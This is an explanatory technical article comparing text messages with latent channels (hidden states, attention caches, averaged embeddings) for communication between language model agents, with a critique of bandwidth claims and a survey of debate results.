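# Text and internal-state channels for communication between language model agents

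## How language model agents pass messages to each other

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to reason, plan and act in repeated cycles, often with tools such as web search. Many systems put several agents on one task, and those agents have to exchange information. They usually use a text channel, in which the sender writes a message and the receiver gets it as part of its prompt. Language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so the sender has to turn its vectors into words, which the receiver then turns back into vectors. Since 2023, researchers have built internal-state channels, which skip the words and pass some of the sender's vectors directly into the receiver's computation. Papers on the subject mostly call this latent communication.

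### Who sends to whom

The simplest arrangement is a chain. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of four agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Each agent receives the question and the previous agent's output, and the solver gives the answer. The paper also tests a group of specialists. A code agent, a math agent and a science agent work on the question separately, and a summarizer combines their responses.

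In a debate, every agent both sends and receives messages. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model first answered a question independently. Each copy then received the other copies' answers in its prompt and updated its response, and this step was repeated over further rounds. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67% for a single agent to 82%. A majority vote without any exchange reached 69%, so the gain came from the messages and not just from having more attempts.

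Adding agents helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team arrangements across 260 configurations, holding tools and computing budgets equal. On financial analysis, a team under a central coordinator raised the average success rate from 0.35 to 0.63. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms. This is partly because a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, while a team has to compress that history into messages and loses some of it.

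A richer channel might reduce that loss, but only if the sender has something the receiver lacks. Every agent in Zou and colleagues' chain and specialist group sees the full question, so a message can carry the sender's work on the problem but no new facts about it. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) includes a game in which only the sender learns which landmark a person is at, and the receiver has to name the country that person is in. Without a message, the receiver can only guess.

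### One message, step by step

Suppose a planner is working out which of two juice cartons is the better buy, and it sends the solver the message "Compute the price per ounce first." Both agents are copies of Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download.

Models read and write text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token is usually a word or part of a word. The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *One Byte, One Token* (2026) gives an average of 4.35 bytes of English per token for the tokenizer of a later model in the family. At that rate, the planner's message is seven or eight tokens long.

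Before it writes anything, the planner has to process its own prompt, which contains its instructions and the question. For each token the model looks up a row in a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B, and it is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through 36 layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as adding two updates to the vector at each position:

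hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token position after layer l, and h₀ is the embedding. The term aₗ comes from attention, which gathers information from this position and earlier ones, and fₗ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. An "activation" is any intermediate vector in the model, including hidden states. An embedding represents a token in isolation, but after a few layers the hidden state at the same position also reflects the preceding text.

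To produce the next token, the model takes the final hidden state at the last position and converts it into one score for every item in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores zᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how spread out the probabilities are. At a low temperature, almost all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and at a high temperature the distribution flattens. The system then selects one token, either the most probable or a random draw, and discards the other 151,668 probabilities. In the example it selects "Compute", which becomes the next input and goes through all 36 layers. The system then selects "the" from the resulting distribution. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

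The solver's software inserts the finished text into the solver's prompt. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens again, and the model looks up their embeddings and runs its 36 layers. Since the agents are copies of one model, the embeddings match the planner's exactly, but the hidden states don't. At the word "ounce", the planner's hidden state could include information from its whole prompt and any reasoning it had written before the message. The solver's hidden state at that word can include information only from its own prompt and the message up to that point. If the planner had already worked out that the larger carton was probably cheaper but didn't write it down, that information is lost and the solver has to work it out again, even though the models are identical and the text arrived intact.

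### Keys, values and the attention cache

Attention needs a closer look, because much of the work on internal-state channels relies on how it stores its results. In each layer, the model computes three further vectors from the hidden state at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including that one, and it turns the results into weights:

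weight on position j = softmax over j of (q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of a key. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Roughly speaking, a position's key determines how much attention it gets, and its value determines what it contributes. Each layer runs several such comparisons side by side, in units called heads. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads per layer, which share 8 sets of keys and values.

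A position's keys and values don't depend on later positions, so the model can compute them once and store them instead of recomputing them for every new token. This store is the attention cache, or KV cache in most papers. It is large. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) calculates its size for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. One key and one value for each head in each layer makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token, or 128 KiB at 16 bits each.

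Some current models keep this kind of cache in only a fraction of their layers. In Qwen3.8-27B, the model that *One Byte, One Token* modifies, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 keep a running state of fixed size, with no separate entry for each token. Most research on passing caches between agents used models with full attention in every layer.

The cache also explains why a model reads much faster than it writes. When a model reads a prompt, a phase called prefill, all the tokens are available from the start, so it can process every position in parallel and fill the cache in one pass. Writing, or decode, goes one token at a time, since the model cannot process the sixth token of its message before it has chosen the fifth. Each decode step also has to fetch the model's weights and the entire cache from memory to compute one token. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed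 Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the total number of cached positions read as TS + T(T−1)/2 for a prompt of S tokens and an output of T tokens. The second term grows with the square of the output length. A server can fetch the weights once for many requests that it handles together, but, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) points out, each request still has to reread its own cache.

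Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, timed one small model passing a text message to another on a single graphics processor. The sender took 21 milliseconds to read its prompt and 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, or about 16 milliseconds per token. The receiver then read 332 tokens, including the message, in 32 milliseconds, or about 0.1 milliseconds per token. Writing the message took more than four-fifths of the total time, which includes the receiver's answer. These figures would differ for larger models and busier servers.

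### Where an internal state can leave and enter

A system can extract an internal state at any of three points between the planner's prompt and its chosen words, and send that state instead of the words.

The latest internal state a sender can share is the output distribution, computed just before the system selects a token. The sender can pass on all the probabilities by averaging the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability. The result has as many dimensions as a token's embedding, so the receiver can take it as input in place of one. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a debate system this way in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*. The models must share a tokenizer, because otherwise the probabilities would refer to different vocabularies.

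Agents can also pass hidden states, which a system can copy after any layer and at any position. To insert one partway through the receiver, Ramesh and Li pause the receiver after a chosen layer, replace its vector at the last position with the sender's (or combine the two), and run the remaining layers. A hidden state can also replace an input embedding, but hidden states from the last layer differ statistically from the embeddings that the first layer normally receives. Zou and colleagues therefore apply an alignment map, a function that converts vectors from one layer or model into a form that another can use. They use it within a single agent, feeding the agent's last hidden state back as its next input instead of choosing a token. This latent step lets a sender continue its computation without generating text.

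The third place is the attention cache. The system copies the sender's keys and values into the receiver's cache, layer by layer. This can work because a model generates each new token from the stored keys and values and no longer needs the earlier tokens themselves, an assumption that *Agent Primitives* (2026) states explicitly. The receiver continues much as if it had processed the sender's text itself. Keys carry information about position, so the system has to renumber their positions when it joins two caches. The layers and heads also have to correspond, so *Agent Primitives* uses only copies of the same model. For models that differ, Fu and colleagues train an additional network that converts the sender's cache and merges it into the receiver's.

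In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of eighteen works in this area, Liu (2026) points out that prefill already produces hidden states and cache entries for every token of the sender's prompt. If the receiver needs only those, the sender can skip decoding, which would save the 1,312 milliseconds in the hand-off that Fu and colleagues timed. Such a message contains only what the sender computed while reading, so it lacks any reasoning the sender would have done while writing, unless the sender runs latent steps first.

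### From learned vectors to text and back

Agents exchanged vectors before they exchanged sentences. In 2016 two groups trained small neural networks, largely by reinforcement learning, on tasks in which each agent had only a partial view. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus gave every agent the average of the other agents' hidden states as an extra input. In a simulated traffic junction, with the simplest of their networks, cars that shared these vectors failed in 2.2% of runs, compared with 15.8% when they exchanged discrete symbols and 20.6% when they did not communicate. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues used continuous messages only during training, so that error signals could flow back from the receiver to the sender. After training, the system converted the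 messages into discrete ones. A later review, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), observed that a continuous link in effect makes two agents into one large network.

Earlier agents had to develop a code from nothing, which remained difficult. Pretrained language models came with a shared language, which made text the obvious medium. Text was also the only medium that commercial services offered. The debate method of Du and colleagues uses only the models' written answers, so it works with models whose internals are inaccessible. An internal-state channel needs access to both models' computations. Liu credits the recent growth of these channels partly to model families such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers publish the weights, so anyone who runs the models can read and overwrite their hidden states and caches. Developers who rent a closed model through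 a text interface can still use only the text channel.

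## How much information a text message can hold

Many papers on internal-state channels argue from bandwidth, meaning how much information a message can carry. The argument has three premises:

1. A token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so it carries at most 15 to 17 bits.
2. A hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, which take up tens of thousands of bits.
3. The receiver can use most of those bits and doesn't already have them.

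If all three premises are true, agents that communicate in text fail to share nearly everything they have computed. The limit on tokens is correct and follows from counting. The size of a hidden state is also easy to check, but we can conclude less from it than it seems. Most of the argument's problems come from the premise about the receiver, which papers rarely defend.

### Counting messages

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so n bits can single out one possibility among 2ⁿ. Suppose a sender writes K tokens from a vocabulary of V. It could write Vᴷ different messages. However much the sender has computed, the text tells the receiver only which of those messages arrived, and that is worth at most

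log₂(Vᴷ) = K log₂ V bits

This is the capacity of the message. Allowing shorter messages as well barely changes it, since messages of the full length vastly outnumber them.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, reach the same limit by a route that brings in the sender's hidden states:

I(S; E) ≤ I(S; y) ≤ H(y) ≤ K log₂ V

Here S is the hidden states behind the message, y is its tokens, and E is the embeddings that the receiver looks up. I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. H is entropy, the average uncertainty about something before seeing it. The embeddings depend only on the tokens, so they can't carry more information about the hidden states than the tokens do. The tokens can't carry more than their own entropy, which is greatest when every message is equally likely. For a vocabulary size V of about 150,000,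 log₂ V is about 17.2, so a 64-token message can hold at most about 1,100 bits. The planner's eight-token message about juice cartons can hold at most about 138 bits.

A sender could reach this limit only by making every sequence of tokens equally likely, and its messages would then look like random strings of word fragments. English is much more predictable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how predictable it is by having people guess the next letter of a text. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry 4.8 bits per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) recounts that Shannon's estimate for printed English was about 1 bit per character, and that later measurements with language models confirmed it.

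Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had language models play the same guessing game with far more preceding text. If a model gives the actual next token a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to record it. On web pages, the average number of bits per token was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, because distant text still helped the models guess. One model had a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, with an average of 4.79 characters per token. At Shannon's rate of 1 bit per character, each token carries just under 5 bits on average, while the maximum for that vocabulary is 16.6. A 64-token message in ordinary English would then carry about 300 bits, compared with a maximum of about 1,100.

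Text written by language models can be more predictable still. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured models' "branching factor", which is the exponential of the average entropy per token and roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Training a model to follow instructions reduced this number two- to fivefold overall. In some cases it fell from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response, a drop from about 3.6 bits per token to 0.26.

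Such a message can still carry a lot of information to a receiver that hasn't seen the sender's prompt. Yang and colleagues measured how predictable the output is *given the prompt*, so 0.26 bits is the information each token gives a receiver that already has the sender's prompt and weights. That information is only about which random draws the sender made. Suppose the sender's prompt contains an access code and an instruction to pass it on. The message's branching factor is close to 1, because the sender has only one sensible thing to write, but a receiver that has never seen the code learns all of it.

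### Where the figure of 40,000 bits comes from

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares a token of about 15 bits with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each. The hidden state takes up 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many as the token. Fifteen bits corresponds to a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, but using 17 bits would still give a ratio of about 2,400.

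The survey put a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state at about 40,000 bits to compare two ways for a single model to reason. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures when discussing messages between agents. Liu gives the same figures, but the vector Liu describes has at least 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, or at least 131,072 bits in total.

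The number of bits in a hidden state measures its storage size. A hidden state of Qwen3-8B takes up 65,536 bits in a 16-bit format and 131,072 in a 32-bit format, even though the model has computed nothing new. To calculate capacity, we need to know how many different vectors the receiver can tell apart.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, give a formula that makes this explicit. Their system compresses the results of an agent's web searches into a few vectors, and they put the capacity of m such vectors at

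m × d_eff × log₂ B bits

where d_eff is the number of coordinates that can vary usefully and B is the number of distinguishable values for each. They hold fixed whatever context the encoder and the agent already share, and assume that every combination of values can occur. The figure of 40,960 bits follows from setting d_eff to 2,560 and B to 65,536. In other words, it assumes that changing any of the 2,560 numbers by the smallest possible amount would give the receiver a different message.

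### A theorem with three values per dimension

Zou and colleagues make a much more modest assumption in a theorem about LatentMAS, their system of agents that reason in latent steps. Under the theorem, if text can express all the hidden states from m latent steps without loss, it must be at least on the order of d × m / log V tokens long, where d is the number of dimensions in each hidden state and V is the vocabulary size. To illustrate, they write that latent steps "can be" 235.7, 377.1 or 471.4 times more efficient than text for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively.

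These ratios come from an assumption set out in the paper's appendix. It treats every hidden state as a sum of d independent "semantic" directions, each with a coefficient of 0, +1 or −1. A coefficient of 0 means that the feature is absent, and the other two mean that it is present in a positive or negative sense. The rest of the proof is counting. There are 3ᵈ possible hidden states and 3ᵈᵐ possible sequences of m of them, while m′ tokens allow only Vᵐ′ messages. For every sequence to have its own message, Vᵐ′ must be at least 3ᵈᵐ, so

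m′ ≥ m × d ln 3 / ln V

With Qwen3's vocabulary and widths of 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120, this formula gives ratios of 235.8, 377.2 and 471.5, each within about 0.1 of the published value.

The ratios depend on the choice of three values per dimension, which nobody measured. With two values, the ratio for Qwen3-8B would be 238, and with all 65,536 values of a 16-bit number it would be about 3,800. The theorem also sets a very demanding standard, since the text has to identify the exact hidden states among all those that could occur. A solver that needs to know which carton is cheaper doesn't need the exact hidden states.

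By the theorem's ratio, ten latent steps in Qwen3-8B would be as expressive as 3,771 tokens of text. In the paper's own test on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a chain of four Qwen3-8B agents scored 99.1% when communicating in text, with 2,085 tokens of output, and 98.8% when communicating through latent states. Any advantage of several hundredfold in expressiveness had no visible effect on the answers, though the questions are easy enough that neither channel had much room to help.

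### How many bits a receiver can use

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much text a language model can read from one vector. They placed a single trainable vector in front of the model and kept the model's weights fixed. For each text, they adjusted the vector until the model could reproduce as much of the text as possible. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy.

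Some of that comes from the model's ability to predict English text, so they also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction was about 4,866 bits for book extracts, 4,769 for recent fan fiction and 4,541 for random words, so the limit depends on how surprising a text is and hardly at all on its length or subject.

The vector has 4,096 numbers and takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model could use about 7% of those bits, or 1.2 bits per number. This is closer to Zou and colleagues' assumption of three values, which gives 1.6 bits per number, than to the 16 bits behind the popular comparison. A single token in this model could carry at most 17 bits, so it would take at least 287 tokens to carry as much information as one carefully prepared vector, or about a thousand tokens of ordinary prose.

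However, this is close to a best case. The researchers optimized each vector separately for a text they already had, whereas a model produces hidden states as a by-product of predicting the next token. Kuratov and colleagues report that when a trained network produces the vectors, it can typically compress at most about ten tokens into each one without loss.

Experiments on agents also suggest that most of the space in a hidden state goes unused. Du, Wang and colleagues, whose paper quotes the figure of 40,000 bits, describe hidden states as having more parameters than the task requires. They trained a sender to replace messages of dozens or hundreds of hidden states with as few as eight, and the receiver remained competitive. Peng and colleagues normally send 64 hidden states. In their tests with Qwen3-4B, the average score over five benchmarks was 82.4% at this setting, 81.1% with 16 hidden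 states and 80.6% with 128. They attribute the drop at 128 to their alignment map, which has to fit all the vectors with one rotation.

### Longer messages and small facts

The 17-bit limit applies to each token, and a sender can write many tokens. Liu acknowledges this and says the practical worry is that a sender with a limited message budget may leave out doubts, alternatives and details. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns the length of the message and the time it takes to write, rather than how much text can hold. Text could carry the 4,866 bits of an optimized vector in 287 tokens if it used the vocabulary perfectly, or in about a thousand tokens of normal English. At the 16 milliseconds per token that Fu and colleagues measured for a small model, the shorter message would take about 5 seconds to write and the longer one about 16.

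Many useful messages also contain little information. The answer in Ramesh and Li's landmark game is one of about 200 countries, so it takes less than 8 bits and would fit in a single token. When two copies of Llama-3.1-8B played the game in text, the receiver was right 77% of the time. Copying a hidden state across instead raised this to 83%, and one model that saw both prompts was right 86% of the time. A limit on how much the text could hold can't explain the improvement from copying the hidden state. More likely, the sender wrote the wrong thing in the text version, or the receiver made poor use of what it read.

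### What the receiver could compute for itself

The bandwidth argument also assumes that the bits in a hidden state give the receiver new information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that, for fixed weights, the hidden state at position t is a function of only the first t tokens. It therefore can't contain more information than those tokens do. If the planner's prompt is 100 tokens, its last hidden state holds at most 1,721 bits of information about that prompt, even though it takes up 65,536 bits.

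A model's final hidden state probably doesn't contain less information than the prompt that produced it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same final hidden state. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so the distance is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The paper constructs one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. It then shows that random initialization avoids the zero-volume set with probability one and that ordinary training never moves the weights into it.

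The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, prompts of more than about 3,800 tokens outnumber the possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. But billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same vector. For prompts of ordinary length, then, a hidden state contains the information in the text that produced it, in a form suited to predicting the next token.

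A receiver with the same weights and the same text doesn't need the sender's hidden state, because it can compute the state itself. Given the sender's prompt and full output, a copy of the model can rebuild all the hidden states in a single prefill pass, apart from small rounding differences. Zou and colleagues use this fact to prove that passing an attention cache loses nothing. They show that a receiver that takes over the cache ends up with the same keys and values as one that rereads the sender's inputs. Taking over the cache saves the time needed for that rereading.

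Ramesh and Li point out a limiting case in which a transfer of 65,536 bits conveys no information. Suppose two copies of one model get the same prompt, and the system copies the sender's hidden state at layer 26 into the same layer of the receiver. The vector a that arrives is identical to the vector b already there, so replacing b with a, or with the mean of the two, changes nothing. Adding them gives 2b, which may disturb the receiver's answer but adds no information about the question. For this reason, Ramesh and Li used pairs of different models for their reasoning benchmarks. Models with different training store different facts in their weights, so even with identical prompts the sender's hidden state can reflect something the receiver never learned.

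Text can carry new information between copies of a model even when they have all read the same input. In the debate experiment by Du, Li and colleagues, three copies of a model received the same arithmetic problem, and exchanging written answers helped far more than a majority vote did. The copies' hidden states after reading the problem would have been identical, but each copy drew its tokens at random, so each attempt contained working that the others had not done. Latent steps involve no random draws, so all three copies would have taken the same ones.

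### What a short message cannot convey

A narrower version of the bandwidth argument holds when the receiver lacks the sender's context and the message may occupy only K positions in the receiver's input. A text message can then convey at most K log₂ V bits about that context, where V is the vocabulary size. A message made of vectors can convey much more, with several thousand bits per vector in the best case measured so far.

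Suppose a sender has read a 2,000-token report that the receiver hasn't seen. At 4.8 bits per token, the report contains about 9,600 bits. A 64-token message can hold at most 1,100 bits, and closer to 300 in normal English, so the sender must leave out most of the report. Two vectors optimized as Kuratov and colleagues describe could hold roughly all of it, but no agent yet produces such vectors while reading.

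How much a text message's limited capacity matters depends on what the receiver has to do. When it is clear in advance that the receiver needs the date of a contract, the sender can write the date in a few tokens and safely omit the rest. A summary is riskier when the receiver's needs are unclear, because it may omit a detail that the receiver needs and can't recover from the message.

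## What a model discards when it chooses a word

A message can leave out information even when it has room for it. Suppose the planner gives a 51% chance that the larger juice carton is the better buy, and writes "Buy the larger carton." The receiver can't tell from this that the planner was almost evenly split, though adding "but it's nearly a toss-up" would take only a handful of tokens. The problem is fidelity rather than capacity. Fidelity is how much of the sender's internal state a receiver can recover from the message the sender actually wrote.

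Text loses fidelity because a model computes a probability for every possible next token and then keeps only one token. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this a many-to-one projection because a near-tie and a confident decision can produce the same words, so the receiver can't tell them apart. Liu writes that sampling a token discards all of the alternatives, their relative probabilities, the salience of different parts of the context, and the uncertainty. This slightly overstates the loss, since a later sentence can mention the alternative, and a copy of the model with the sender's whole prompt could recompute the probabilities, although receivers often don't have that prompt.

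### Three debaters and a close vote

Suppose three debaters have to choose between answers A and B.

| Debater | Probability of A | Probability of B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.99 | B |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.66 | |

If each debater writes only its preferred answer, A wins by two votes to one. If they share their probabilities, B wins with an average of (0.49 + 0.49 + 0.99) / 3, or about 0.66. The case for B would be stronger still if the debaters started from even odds and each drew on independent evidence. It would then be right to multiply their odds, which gives (49/51)² × 99, or about 91 to 1 in favor of B.

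Sharing probabilities helps only if they are reasonably well calibrated, that is, if answers with a probability of 0.99 are right far more often than answers with a probability of 0.51. Suppose instead that each debater is right 70% of the time, however confident it is. Then two votes to one for A make it 70% likely, but averaging the probabilities picks the less likely answer.

A model's token probabilities also differ somewhat from its beliefs about the answer. Much of the spread at a typical position concerns wording, such as whether to begin with "The" or "So". Once a model has argued for A, it usually gives A nearly all the probability at the end, even if another attempt would have argued for B. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) drew repeated answers to factual questions from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 46% of the questions, the samples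 contained more than one distinct answer, and a single response would not have shown this variation.

Tang, Su and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about reasoning in *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory*. A model may have several routes open to it but writes down only one, and if that one is wrong, the receiver can't recover the others. However, at the point where two routes diverge, the discarded probabilities cover only the first token of the rival route. The model never computes the rest, so part of what text seems to lose never existed.

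### Facts that fade before the output

Some information disappears before the model computes its token probabilities. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied this in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. For each of 47 relations, such as the sport a person plays, the paper derived a linear function from eight examples, applied it to the hidden state at the subject's name, and checked whether the result matched the word the full model would produce.

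For the sport relation, the function worked on hidden states from about layer 7 to layer 17, after which its accuracy fell sharply. The paper's hypothesis is that later layers drop facts about the subject to make room for the next word. In support of this, the accuracy didn't fall when the prompt made the fact itself the next word after the name. When GPT-J read "Bill Bradley was a", two such functions could extract the senator's earlier sport and his university from its hidden states, though the next word need not reveal either.

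Ramesh and Li take this as a reason to send a hidden state from a middle layer, since the final layers discard information that a receiver could use. But fewer than half of the relations passed 60% accuracy, and for company CEOs no linear method got above 6%, even though GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies when prompted. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) suggests that accuracy depends on how readily the subject evokes the answer. A receiver built from the same model would derive the same facts from reading "Bill Bradley", so losing them matters mainly when the receiver is a different model or the message leaves out the name.

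*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that token probabilities miss some of what a model has stored. It tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions and measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear classifier that read the hidden states did better than any method based on token probabilities, by a relative 40% on average, though by only 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to supply that answer before the classifier could recognize it, so a receiver couldn't read it directly from the hidden states. Still, a channel that passes on token probabilities can't recover the information they miss.

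### CIPHER: sending an average of all the words

CIPHER, the debate system that Pham and colleagues built, does pass on probabilities. Their motivating example is an arithmetic problem in which LLaMA2-70B wrote "9" where it should have written "6", its less favored token. At each step t, CIPHER sends the vector

ē⁽ᵗ⁾ = Σᵢ pᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ eᵢ

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i and pᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is its probability. The rounds run as they do in a text debate, but each response is a series of these averaged vectors, and the debater feeds each one back as its own next input. It stops when the nearest token embedding is the end marker's, or when it reaches a length limit. After the last round, the system replaces each vector with the nearest token and takes the final answer from the debater with the lowest temperature.

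The first debater would send 0.51 of A's embedding plus 0.49 of B's. The receiver would have to interpret that mixture, although it was trained only on whole tokens, and no step in this method computes the 0.66 from the example above. The weights also depend on the temperature. If a debater gives one token a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, it sends weights of 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.15, and 56% and 44% at 1.75. Those two temperatures worked best for LLaMA2-70B on arithmetic, so the weights the debaters sent didn't exactly match their probabilities.

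In three-round debates between two copies of LLaMA2-70B, switching from text to CIPHER raised accuracy from 81.1% to 85.0% on arithmetic, from 49.2% to 52.4% on formal logic, and from 64.8% to 66.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The arithmetic and GSM8K tests had 200 questions each, so the GSM8K gain amounts to two or three questions. Another experiment better supports the idea behind the method. Performance stayed close to that of full CIPHER when Pham and colleagues used averaged vectors only where the model was uncertain and ordinary tokens elsewhere, but it fell sharply when they did the reverse.

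The gains haven't held up well on newer models. Tang and colleagues reran CIPHER on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and it scored below plain text in 17 of 24 comparisons. Half of those comparisons are weak tests of the idea because they used a temperature of zero, which gives the top token all the weight, so CIPHER should send the same message as text. It still scored lower in nine of those twelve, so something other than discarded probabilities affected the results. The other twelve were debates at the models' default temperatures, where CIPHER scored lower in eight, higher in three and the same in one. Pham and colleagues had tuned the temperatures for each task, and CIPHER may well need that tuning.

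CIPHER needs the models to share a vocabulary, but their embeddings can differ. When LLaMA-65B sent messages to LLaMA2-70B, the system applied the sender's probabilities to the receiver's embeddings. Models that split text into tokens differently have no one-to-one match between their vocabularies. *J-Comm* (2026), a later method, also starts from a shared vocabulary but includes an extension to different ones.

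### State deltas: text with something added

Tang and colleagues keep the text and send extra vectors alongside it. While the sender writes, the system records its hidden state at a chosen layer l for every token, and subtracts the state at the previous token:

sᵢ = hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁

For the first token, the previous state is the one at the end of the sender's prompt. The receiver then reads the message as usual, but after layer l the system adds sᵢ to the receiver's hidden state for token i before the next layer runs. In the planner's message, the vector for "ounce" would be the change in the planner's state between "per" and "ounce".

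The sender transmits changes because its raw states are full of its own instructions and context, which could interfere with the receiver's. Subtracting one state from its neighbor should cancel much of what the two share. When Tang and colleagues added the raw states instead, performance was worse than with the changes in all eight comparisons, and worse than with text alone in four. The choice of layer matters too. They picked between one and three layers per model using a separate dataset, and found that modifying every layer badly damaged performance.

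In one group of tasks, two agents each held half of the retrieved documents and questioned each other for up to five rounds. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, state deltas raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 49.7% to 54.8%. The two Qwen models gained about one point each. Gains were mostly larger in debates, where both agents saw the same question. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 63.5% to 69.5% on college mathematics and from 60.9% to 65.7% on formal logic, but only from 93.1% to 93.4% on GSM8K.

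This pattern fits the idea that the vectors convey something about the sender's reasoning more than they convey extra facts. The measurements are imprecise, however. For Llama on college mathematics, the paper reports a gain over text of 1.5 points in one set of figures and 5.2 in another. The method also requires both agents to be copies of one model.

### Writing "I am 51% sure"

The sender could also state its confidence, but this works only if the number is accurate and the receiver acts on it. In the three-debater example, stating "51% A, 49% B" would be enough, since it contains everything that the average uses.

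Models are poor at describing the range of answers they might give. Kirchhof and colleagues asked 16 models for such descriptions and compared them with actual samples. Neither a direct request nor step-by-step reasoning consistently beat giving only the top answer. With step-by-step reasoning, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model offered several possibilities on 36% of the questions where its samples all agreed. Drawing 10 or 20 answers and having the model summarize them worked for nearly every model, but took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as generating one answer.

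Software can compute a rougher number without extra generation if it has access to the token probabilities. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) averages −log p over the tokens of an agent's answer and adds the result to the agents' prompts as text. The receiver can't tell from this single score what the alternative was.

Receivers don't necessarily make good use of such scores either. Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), in *DebUnc*, ran debates between three copies of Mistral-7B, whose average accuracy was 53% without confidence scores. They then used the correct answers to label every correct response with a confidence of 10 and every incorrect one with a 1, but accuracy rose only to 57%. When they used the same perfect information to scale the receiver's attention toward correct responses, accuracy reached 67%. This scaling leaves almost no attention on the incorrect responses, so the receiver has little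 chance to choose them. With a realistic confidence measure, accuracy was 54% with labels and 55% with attention scaling.

Training helps with both problems. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, used reinforcement learning to teach agents to attach a score from 0 to 10 to each answer and to take account of the others' scores. The reward for the score was

z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w)

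up to a scaling factor, where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and w is the score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Confident mistakes therefore cost a lot. Without this training, debate did worse than a simple majority vote in 11 of 16 comparisons. With it, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 29.0% for a vote. Some of that comes from practice at combining answers. Compared with agents that had trained to combine answers without the confidence reward, and starting from similarly diverse answers, the confidence-trained agents did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.6 points on average.

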